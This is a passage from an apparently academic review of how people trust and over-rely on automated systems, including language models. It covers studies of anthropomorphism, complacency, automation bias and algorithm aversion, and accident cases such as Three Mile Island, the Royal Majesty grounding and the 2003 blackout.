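In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people in the United States, aged 18 to 90, use a simulated language model. It answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants rated the system as more humanlike and its information as more accurate when it also spoke. The word "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but only in one context. The experiment did not vary how accurate the answers were, so it cannot show whether hearing a voice makes people slower to notice errors.

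Speech can make a system seem both more human and more capable. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They had 115 people, mostly of student age, hold more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. Through instructions to the model, they varied its warmth and competence for about half of the participants, and its *cognitive empathy* (working out what the user feels) and *affective empathy* (seeming to share the feeling) for the rest. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings rose between the lowest and highest level of each quality.

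| Quality varied | Rise in human likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | no significant effect | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | no significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Trust in the chatbot and how human it seemed can change independently, since competence raised only trust and affective empathy raised only perceived human likeness. Warmth raised both, but it raised trust only about a quarter as much as competence did.

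The effect of warmth on trust also did not depend significantly on how competent the chatbot was. Warmth seems to have added a little trust at every level of competence, and people still responded to competence itself. This part of the experiment had 58 people, so Kadambi and colleagues could have missed a modest difference. They also recorded only what people said. In addition, a chatbot told to be less competent may sound worse without being wrong more often.

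Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also recorded behaviour. They asked 410 US adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer supposedly from ChatGPT, and let them change their own. These answers actually came from participants in an earlier study. The adults also rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning, deciding and knowing, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear. On a scale of 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

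People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, with ten extra points on the scale corresponding to roughly three more percentage points of advice taken. Those who attributed more capacity for experience to it took its advice less often, though this relationship was weaker (p = 0.042). The researchers suggest that people may expect a machine with emotions to be biased or unpredictable on factual questions, but that the result could differ for personal advice, where a capacity for emotion may seem more relevant.

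People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take it (a correlation of −0.10). A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire answers would have concluded that seeing a language model as conscious leads people to rely on it.

Colombatto and colleagues measured attribution but did not manipulate it, so their results cannot establish causation. For example, someone who already thinks ChatGPT is good at geography will probably both call it intelligent and accept its answers. The study's list of intelligent capacities also mixes planning and deciding, which are close to agency, with memory and knowledge, which are closer to competence at a quiz.

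The quiz participants switched in 58% of disagreements, coincidentally the same rate as in the drone simulation. Switching this often was over-reliance in the drone simulation, but it was harmless in the quiz because the advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. Their accuracy went from 62.7% to 63.1%. The quiz participants didn't adjust to the quality of the advice either, since those who happened to receive better advice were not significantly more likely to take it.

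People may also attribute agency to a system because it performs well. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 306 people a plain-text translation tool with no avatar, voice or persona. Some translations kept more of the original content, and others were written to be easier to read. With simple stories, people rated the more faithful translations higher for quality, saw more intelligence and agency in the system, and trusted it more. With difficult literary and philosophical prose, they did not reliably rate the more faithful translations as better, although these again kept more of the original.

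When people could judge the translations, their trust in the tool and the agency they attributed to it both followed its performance. Their ratings stopped following performance when they couldn't judge the translations, even though the tool had no face or voice to mislead them. Mao and colleagues' results also help explain why agency and trust have no fixed relationship. Their tool seemed more like an agent when it translated well, while the gadgets in earlier experiments seemed more like agents when they were unpredictable, and being unpredictable also made them seem less efficient. An operator may think a leak detector has a will of its own because it finds leaks before she does, or because it sounds at odd hours, but she is likely to trust only the first detector.

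### The claim that anthropomorphism causes overtrust

The table compares the main experiments by what they changed and what they recorded.

| Experiment | Changed attribution or only measured it | Stated trust or reliance | Varied reliability | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues, self-driving car | Changed it | Stated trust, and calmness in a crash | No | Higher overall, but not on the questionnaire alone |
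| Hapsari and colleagues, word guessing | Changed how humanlike the adviser was | Both | Yes | Little evidence that trust lasted longer |
| Carter and colleagues, ship spotting | Changed it | Both | Yes, with visibility | None from appearance |
| Holbrook and colleagues, drone mission | Changed the robot's form | Reliance | No, advice always random | None from physical presence, modest from human likeness |
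| Cohn and colleagues, simulated language model | Changed it | Stated accuracy and risk | No | Higher with speech |
| Kadambi and colleagues, chatbot | Changed it | Stated trust | Varied apparent competence | Small from warmth, large from competence |
| Colombatto and colleagues, ChatGPT quiz | Only measured it | Both | Not systematically | Reliance higher with attributed intelligence, lower with experience |
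| Mao and colleagues, translation | Changed the translations, then measured it | Stated trust | Varied faithfulness to the original | Rose with attributed agency where people could judge quality |

There is good evidence that humanlike features make people attribute more of a mind to a machine. Their effect on trust is less consistent, and it is often larger in what people say than in what they do. The least tested question is whether the added trust is too high. *Almost Human* found that people kept trusting humanlike agents for longer as the agents' advice got worse, but its replication found little sign of this. A humanlike appearance also made no difference to how well the ship spotters used SAM's advice. The general claim that anthropomorphism causes overtrust therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

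A narrower and more plausible claim is that humanlike design can add unwarranted trust when people cannot judge the system's performance for themselves. Reani and colleagues tested something close to this with 1,256 people who used a financial adviser with various humanlike designs. Among people with little financial knowledge, those who found the adviser more humanlike had more confidence in its ability and therefore saw less risk in following it. Among people with more financial knowledge, those who found it more humanlike saw more risk. These findings are correlational because Reani and colleagues measured how humanlike each person found the adviser, and perceived risk is only indirect evidence of what people would do with their money. But the findings agree with *Almost Human*, which found that uncertainty strengthened the effect of humanlike design.

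There is little evidence about trained operators, because most of the participants were students or members of the public. Even the submarine task used undergraduates earning course credit. Operators know more about the process they supervise, so a friendly voice should influence them less. But they may wait years for a leak to reveal whether their detector works. Until then, an operator who relies on the detector's silence gets almost as little feedback as the people in the drone simulation. To find out whether a voice would make this worse, a researcher could give one group of trained operators a detector with a voice and another group the same detector without one, let it slowly start to miss leaks in a simulator, and record how long each group took to begin checking the pressures by hand.

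## Relying too much and relying too little

An operator who rarely checks her leak detector may be relying on it too much, or her time may be better spent on other tasks. Psychologists study over-reliance mostly under two names. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation bias* is relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of an alarm, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Under-reliance can do as much damage, because an operator who dismisses a true alarm loses as much oil as one who never looked for the leak.

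### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency concerns how someone monitors a machine over hours or months, while automation bias concerns how they make a particular decision. Suppose a pipeline operator used to compare the flows into and out of the line every shift and now does so every two weeks. If the risks call for a check every shift, she is complacent, even if nothing leaks and she never makes a wrong decision. Now suppose a program recommends closing a valve upstream of a pumping station, while the pressures on the next screen point to a leak downstream. If she closes the valve without looking at the pressures, she shows automation bias, which she could do even on her first day.

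Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice although other information contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system has not prompted her. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) add in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the contradictory evidence has to be available to her. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction when no instrument contradicts it is unlucky rather than biased. Automation bias and complacency overlap most in errors of omission, since an operator who misses a leak because the detector gave no alarm has often stopped checking as well.

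### Checking too seldom

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand in a flight simulation. An automated routine monitored for system malfunctions but missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, over four 30-minute sessions. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with variable automation. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

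The last result doesn't necessarily contradict the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited, because the sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as she thought people could keep watch. It suggests that complacency isn't simply laziness or blind faith, because people watched well when they had nothing else to do.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review that explains both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete, people give less attention to the one that automation seems to be handling. As long as the automation works, this does no harm, so they give it even less. They may stop looking at the raw readings, or look at them without taking them in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone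 does not remove it. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier listed influences on monitoring in *Humans and Automation*, including workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its status indicators are.

Competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces. Someone with a single task can still save effort by relying on the system. Trust matters too. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over.

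Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected to how researchers had measured complacency. An operator with twenty instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so she has to sample them. Even if she samples at the best possible rate, she will miss some signals that come and go between looks. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to state how often the operator should have looked and show that she looked less often. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they wrote that "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

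Calculating the best rate of checking requires three quantities. Let *c* be the value of the work an operator loses to each check, λ the average number of times an hour her detector breaks down silently, and *h* the expected damage from each hour with a broken detector. If she checks every *T* hours, she loses work worth *c/T* an hour. A breakdown lasts *T*/2 hours on average before she finds it, so breakdowns cause about λ*hT*/2 in damage an hour. The total loss is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*).

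If an hour with a broken detector is 20 times as bad as having to make one check, and the detector breaks down once in 1,000 hours, an operator should check it every ten hours. If a new detector breaks down a quarter as often, she should check it every twenty. She is therefore right to halve her checks when she gets the better detector, even though a breakdown will then go unnoticed for ten hours on average.

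*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes this approach to a flight simulation with one automated task. Its model assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention, and the lowest-cost way was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. Unlike the rate calculated above, the model's best rate does not depend on reliability, so whether people count as complacent can depend on which costs the researcher includes.

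Moray and Inagaki's objection is sound as a point about evidence, and investigators should be more cautious about using the word "complacency" because of it. But it doesn't invalidate the 1993 experiment. Participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same tasks as those whose automation was constant, and they caught more failures. The constant-reliability group could therefore have caught more too, though perhaps only by neglecting the tracking task.

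Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey came closer to meeting the objection in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and compared the information participants looked at with the information needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants often checked less than they needed to. Those who had seen the aid fail a few times during training checked significantly more, but still not always enough.

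Training of this kind is probably the best-supported remedy for complacency, and it suits control rooms because an engineer can make a detector fail in a simulator without causing a spill. It takes simulator time, and operators who check more have less time for other work. Trainers also have to keep the failures realistically rare, because an operator who sees the detector fail in every exercise may learn to ignore it.

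### Following wrong advice

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated monitoring aid. The aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, while the gauges were always right. People with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while people with only the gauges responded to 97% of those events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, people followed it about 65% of the time.

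Professionals make both kinds of error. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots facing an engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In a later study, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. In an experiment with 120 final-year medical students, wrong advice from prescribing software in simple cases increased errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with having no software. One likely reason is that students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice.

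Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. A person shows weak bias when she follows the system without consulting evidence that she could easily have consulted, and strong bias when she has seen the evidence against the system's advice and follows it anyway. They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence, close to complacency, and strong bias as deference, in which she treats the system's judgment as more credible than her own simply because it comes from the system. They think such deference compromises her autonomy and her duty to exercise judgment when the stakes are high.

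Their main example of strong bias is an experiment by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure made the errors from harmful switches larger, but did not make those switches more common.

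Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an expert's confidence in her own estimate does not determine whether her trust in a system is calibrated, since calibration depends on what the system can do. This is their reply to the objection that an expert who is unsure of her estimate may be sensible to defer. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, but he defers because the system has usually been right.

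The loan officer does seem biased, because he ignores a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. The evidence that the pathologists were biased is less convincing. They had no such reason, and an expert cannot know in advance which switches will turn out badly, so the 38 switches that turned out wrong should not be called biased just because of their results. A split of 38 to 29 is also well within what chance would produce if switching made no difference on average.

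An experiment by Klingbeil and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, is better evidence. Participants in a game saw their partner's record, formed a view of the partner, and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The AI label therefore led some participants to act against their own stated view of the partner, although they had the same evidence as the others.

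The distinction is useful to designers because the two forms need different remedies. Putting the pressure readings beside the recommendation may correct weak bias, but it is unlikely to help an operator with strong bias, who has already looked at them. Some deference comes from self-protection rather than bias, and neither better displays nor more training would change that. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues mention, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think that tools for predicting reoffending were especially reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

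Designers can also make people decide before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design on 199 participants, along with two others meant to make people think first. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Deciding first also takes time that an operator may not have during a rupture. It doesn't rule out strong bias, since the participants in Klingbeil's experiment had formed their own view before they saw the advice.

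### Wrong answers from a language model

Advice from a language model is easy to accept because it usually comes as a complete answer with reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting such an answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from "cognitive offloading", such as using a calculator, in which a person hands over one step and keeps reasoning about the rest.

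Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short rationale. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone in that experiment could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle.

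| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI gives the right answer | AI gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot in the first experiment followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people without it also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and presumably many of them gave the same tempting answers. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it was available but wrong. People consulted it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so if it had no effect on the rest, consulting it lowered their chance of a right answer by about 27 percentage points.

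Access to the chatbot also made people more confident (77.0% on average, against 65.3% without it), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer.

Following the chatbot may have been reasonable, since participants had no way of knowing that the experimenters had told it to give some wrong answers. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. In their second experiment, a 30-second limit cut the success rate without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot regularly solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

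Payment and feedback helped people judge the chatbot's answers. Without them, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20% of its wrong answers and about 12% of its right ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. With them, people rejected 42% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones, but still accepted most of the wrong ones. Payment and feedback also improved people's unaided work, so when the chatbot was wrong, they did 18.7 points worse than they did alone, compared with 11.7 points for the unpaid group. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the difference between those gaps could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made wrong answers less harmful.

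Feedback after every answer is also hard to provide outside a laboratory, because somebody has to know the right answer already. A pipeline company could give it in exercises but not during a real alarm.

Shaw and Nave present their results as evidence for a third system of thought, artificial and outside the brain, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary for managers reports their view that this system is "as influential in today's decision making as intuition and deliberation". Seven puzzles with a deliberately faulty chatbot cannot show that it is so influential, but they do show that fluent wrong answers can make people perform worse than they would alone, as Skitka and her colleagues had found with a much simpler aid.

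### After a visible error

A machine's mistakes ought to reduce people's reliance on it. In some experiments mistakes hardly reduce it, and in others a single mistake reduces it too much.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and four colleagues, found that a robot's earlier mistakes had almost no effect on whether people followed it in a simulated emergency. In the experiment, which Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, made it go into the wrong room and drive around in circles. The experimenters then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away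 from the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier.

In further trials, the researchers told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, and these volunteers followed it too. Only obvious errors during the emergency made people question the robot, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

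Robinette and his colleagues suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure to participants under time pressure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered less alarming explanations. Participants may have felt that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. These explanations are hard to exclude, because volunteers can reasonably expect university researchers to keep them safe. The experiment shows clearly that the robot's record did not affect what people did, but it is weaker evidence that they trusted the robot with their lives.

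The same laboratory got the opposite result on screen. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report that in their earlier experiments one mistake could cause a large loss of trust. They then tested ways to restore trust in a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. The robot apologised, promised to do better, or gave people extra reasons to trust it. Each could work if the robot did it when next asking people to follow, but not straight after the mistake. An apology isn't evidence that a robot will navigate better, so a company that uses one to correct under-reliance may produce unwarranted trust.

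In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated detector. The students expected the aid to be good before they used it, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. The researchers thought that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out. Telling students why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when this was not warranted. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a case in which such an explanation raised trust although participants knew that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had.

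Explanations can therefore replace under-reliance with over-reliance. They should work better if they help people predict particular errors, such as the aid missing soldiers in deep shadow. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review of six studies of AI advice, concludes that explanations influence reliance mainly when they are understandable and relevant to the task.

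Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the rejection of imperfect software in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, sometimes their own. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

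*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, reports an apparently opposite result. People made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people.

The two findings are compatible. Most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst found aversion after people had watched an algorithm err. The tasks also differed, and someone willing to move partway towards an algorithm's estimate may not want to stake her whole bonus on it. In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as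 a result. Experienced operators may well resemble these professionals more than they resemble the students in most experiments on over-reliance.

Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Some adjustments make a forecast worse, but a good algorithm's forecast with small human errors can still be more accurate than one a person makes unaided. The equivalent for a leak detector might be to let operators change its alarm limit within a narrow range.

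Fike and colleagues note that in Klingbeil's experiment, people's stated trust in the AI fell more than their reliance on its advice after it made mistakes. That experiment is the only one of their six studies that deliberately exposed people to errors and measured what they did next, so their general warning has little evidence behind it.

Whether a machine warns people of its failure also matters. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), each participant took four drives in a simulated self-driving car that at some point began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In two of the drives, the screen told them to brake. Data from 50 participants showed that trust in automated driving fell over the session, especially trust in its reliability and its ability to handle complex situations. Trust after each drive depended more on whether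 there had been a warning than on how heavy the traffic was. The car's fault was the same every time, so people seem to have judged the car partly by whether it warned them.

### Frequent false alarms

Most of a leak detector's visible errors are false alarms because leaks are rare. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) told students that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms in a task would be true. Most students responded to roughly the percentage of alarms they had been told would be true.

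If the alarms all look alike, responding to only some of them has the same weakness as following advice only as often as it is right. An operator who responds to a random quarter of her alarms will miss three quarters of the leaks the detector finds.

False alarms can also make people trust a system less when it is silent. On Meyer's analysis, they should make people less willing to act on alarms without changing how much they rely on silence. In an experiment with 32 students, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both kinds of reliance, while an aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance on silence. People apparently conclude from false alarms that the whole system is bad. One advantage is that an operator who doubts the detector's silence may check the pressures more often, but this takes her attention away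 from other work. Overall performance in the experiment suffered more from false alarms than from misses.

Working professionals may cope better with false alarms. In 2009, Wickens and others examined recordings from US air traffic control centres, where nearly half of the alerts about possible collisions were false. They found little evidence that controllers had stopped responding to true ones. Controllers can quickly judge whether an alert is serious by looking at the aircraft on their screens. Pipeline operators may find it harder to judge their alarms because they cannot see the oil.

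A detector can ease the problem by showing how likely a leak is, instead of either sounding or staying silent. The operator can then glance at a weak signal and respond immediately to a strong one, and fewer small leaks are hidden than with a higher alarm limit. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested a similar idea with 30 instructor pilots, who flew a simulator with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, but half also saw its moment-to-moment confidence. Those pilots stalled less often because of ice, were better at judging the aid's accuracy, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

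This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the participants were trained and the researchers measured what they did. But the remedy depends on the displayed confidence being accurate. A detector that reads a drifting meter may report a wrong result with high confidence, and an operator who has learned to follow the display will then be worse off than one who never had it.

Confidence displays also help only if the operator has relevant knowledge that the system lacks. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that showing an AI system's confidence improved the calibration of people's trust but was not enough to improve their decisions. Participants could tell when to doubt the system, but often had no additional knowledge to help them decide the doubtful cases. A pipeline operator who sees a weak signal during a pump start is better able to judge it, provided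 she still knows what the pressures should look like.

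## Errors of trust in infrastructure accidents

People who trust a machine too much in an experiment lose points on a task, but the same error in a control room can uncover a reactor core or spill oil into a river. Official investigators then work out, often to the minute, what the staff knew and how they interpreted it. Their reports on a nuclear plant, a cruise ship, a power grid and an oil pipeline describe people who had false beliefs about a system for between an hour and a half and 33 hours. Some of these people had good reasons for their trust and little chance to correct it, while others had the information they needed to correct it in front of them.

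### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

At 36 seconds past four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, began to stop. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes what followed. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later but stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

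Cooling water escaped through the valve until 6:22, when the staff closed a backup valve in the same line. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. Emergency pumps had started automatically after two minutes, but the operators cut their flow sharply within five, because another instrument suggested that the system held too much water. The core overheated and part of it melted. The Commission thought the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the operators had left those pumps running or closed the backup valve early.

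The operators trusted the light to show the valve's position, but it could only show the command sent to the valve. The two matched whenever the valve worked, so the operators could not have learned the difference from ordinary experience. Their trust was therefore unwarranted even when the light was right. If the valve had become less likely to close, the light would have looked the same and they would have trusted it just as much. The company had more reason than the operators to be careful, because it had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

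The plant's procedures treated a temperature above 200°F in the drain pipe behind the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the company had tolerated a slightly leaking valve for some time, which undermined the best check on the light because the crew were used to readings near 200°F. The shift supervisor also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened. The operators had more than 100 alarms to deal with in the first few minutes, and could not immediately see some key indicators from where they worked.

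The President's Commission blamed a series of "human, institutional, and mechanical failures". It found that the staff had made improper decisions, but that deficient training had left them unprepared. The error about the valve seems mostly due to the display and the company that accepted it. The decision to cut the emergency flow is harder to excuse by the light alone, since falling pressure should have suggested a leak. But the operators' training had taught them to worry about too much water.

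### The Royal Majesty: an alarm that compared two copies of one error

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), found that the cable to the receiver's antenna had come loose within an hour of departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted west of its track for 33 hours. At 22:25 on 10 June, with 1,509 people on board, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

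The officers trusted the receiver to supply satellite positions and an alarm to warn them if it did not. The receiver had a good record over three and a half years on the ship, and when its signal had been poor, the map on the radar display had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded. But the alarm sounded only if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass data, the two positions matched almost exactly, however far the ship had drifted. The positions in the earlier episodes had been erratic, so those episodes had not shown whether the alarm would detect a smooth, steadily growing error. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know of this limitation.

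The officers had other ways to discover the error. When the receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and from then on it displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. The officers knew what the letters meant, but each testified that he had not seen them, although they read positions off that receiver every hour to plot on a chart. The captain had ordered the plotting as a check, but the plotted positions contained the same error because they came from the same receiver. A second navigation receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the ship's true position when it grounded. Two officers said they had compared the receivers from time to time, and another said he treated the second as a backup in case the GPS failed. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing them. The depth alarm could also have warned the officers, perhaps 40 minutes before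 the grounding, but somebody had left it on its harbour setting of zero.

By the last evening, there were visible signs that the ship was not where the display showed it. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and took it for that buoy without sighting it. The target was probably a buoy marking a wreck, 15 miles from the entrance buoy. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts then reported a yellow light, several high red lights, and blue and white water dead ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He would have seen Nantucket on his radar if he had switched it from the 6-mile to the 12-mile range.

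The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, the design of the equipment and the last officer's failure to act. The design had a flaw that no officer could have seen. The receiver marked its positions as invalid in the data it sent, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed it to recognize the mark. The installer had also not used the receiver's connection for a loud external alarm. Still, the last officer bears more of the blame than his colleagues, because he had direct evidence that the display was wrong and his false report kept that evidence from the captain.

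The autopilot's manual had already warned that a navigator may lose interest in overseeing a system that performs faultlessly.

### The 2003 blackout: alarms that had stopped

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. FirstEnergy, the local utility, had software that sounded an alarm when a line or other equipment failed. According to BTW Media, which follows the official chronology, the software failed at about 14:14, and the first of the utility's 345-kilovolt lines to fail that afternoon touched a tree at 15:05:41. For most of the next hour, the grid was weakening and the operators still did not know their alarms had stopped.

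FirstEnergy's operators depended on the software to keep running as well as to report failed lines. Trusting it was reasonable while it ran, but it failed silently, so their trust depended very little on whether it was running. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) found that FirstEnergy had no procedure for keeping its operators informed of whether their monitoring tools worked, and none for testing the tools properly after a repair. A signal sent every minute to confirm that the software was running would have been easy to add, and its absence would have shown the operators when to stop trusting the software.

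The operators needed to know that something was wrong, but the people who could see it were mostly others. The company's computer staff received automatic messages when the server running the alarms failed at 14:41 and again when its backup failed at 14:54. They restarted the main server at 15:08, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back. The operators' first clue was a telephone call at 14:32 from a neighbouring utility about a line that had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's screens showed no record of it. More calls followed as two further 345-kilovolt lines failed, at 15:32 and 15:41. None of the three lines was carrying more than its rated load, but they had sagged into trees that the company should have trimmed. The operators tended to discount the callers' reports because their own screens looked normal, and they realised only at about 15:42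 that the screens were out of date. The loss of a fourth line at 16:05:57 began a cascade that nobody could stop.

A regional coordinator should have provided a second check. *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) reported that the coordinator's staff had spoken to FirstEnergy at least three times while the trouble was growing. But the coordinator's analysis tool gave no reliable results for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on after a repair.

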